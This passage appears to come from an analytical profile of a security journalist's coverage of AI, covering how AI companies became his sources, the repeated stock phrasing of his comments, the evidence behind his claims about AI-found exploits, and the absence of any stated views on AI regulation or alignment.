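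AI that finds flaws by the hundred is new, though, and his TNW work covers nothing like it. AI companies have also become sources for his reporting. OpenAI was in the news in 2023 because it had leaked data, but by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing their own security research, and Lakshmanan was reporting it much as he reports security companies' findings. Their research calls for the same caution, since both companies sell the models whose abilities they describe.

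None of this shows how much of his work is about AI. The four stories from autumn 2026 are in the sample because they are about AI, so they can't show that AI made up a larger share of his output than before. The gap before them probably reflects which pages have been found more than what he was writing. A better test would be to count everything he published in the same month of, say, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The headline count for TNW in 2019 worked that way, but no comparable list of his THN articles is available.

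### His own opinions

Lakshmanan's comments on AI in his THN stories usually run to a sentence or two and tend to be worded alike. He wrote that the PhantomRaven case "once again highlights" how criminals are adopting LLMs and saving time and effort, and that the Linux exploits were "once again an indication" of how the most advanced AI is changing security for both attackers and defenders. The repeated wording suggests a stock way of putting a story in context rather than a conclusion specific to that article. The PhantomRaven piece, for example, is about a single developer and has no figures on how many criminals use LLMs or how much time they save.

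Lakshmanan's view of AI has barely changed since issue 4 of the newsletter. In the Linux story, as in 2019, he presented it as useful to both attackers and defenders. But he went further, writing that attackers could use the same abilities to find and exploit new flaws with "minimal effort". OpenAI's run only weakly supports this, because it cost $1.2 million and used a model that wasn't available to the public. Four days later, he was more measured in the introduction to the recap, writing that AI was helping some attackers move faster, "but old mistakes are doing plenty of the work too." That week's lead story, about accounts with no password, supported his point.

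The article on Anthropic's scanner ends by quoting the company's forecast that AI will favour defence within two years, because it will become easier to catch bugs before release and to write secure software from scratch. Lakshmanan neither endorses nor questions the forecast. In the sentence just before it, he writes that attackers are increasingly using AI to find flaws and to attack faster and on a larger scale.

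No interview with Lakshmanan has turned up, nor has any post or article giving his opinion on AI regulation, the risk that advanced AI could escape human control, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The closest is his biography, which mentions an interest in algorithmic accountability but doesn't include his views on it.
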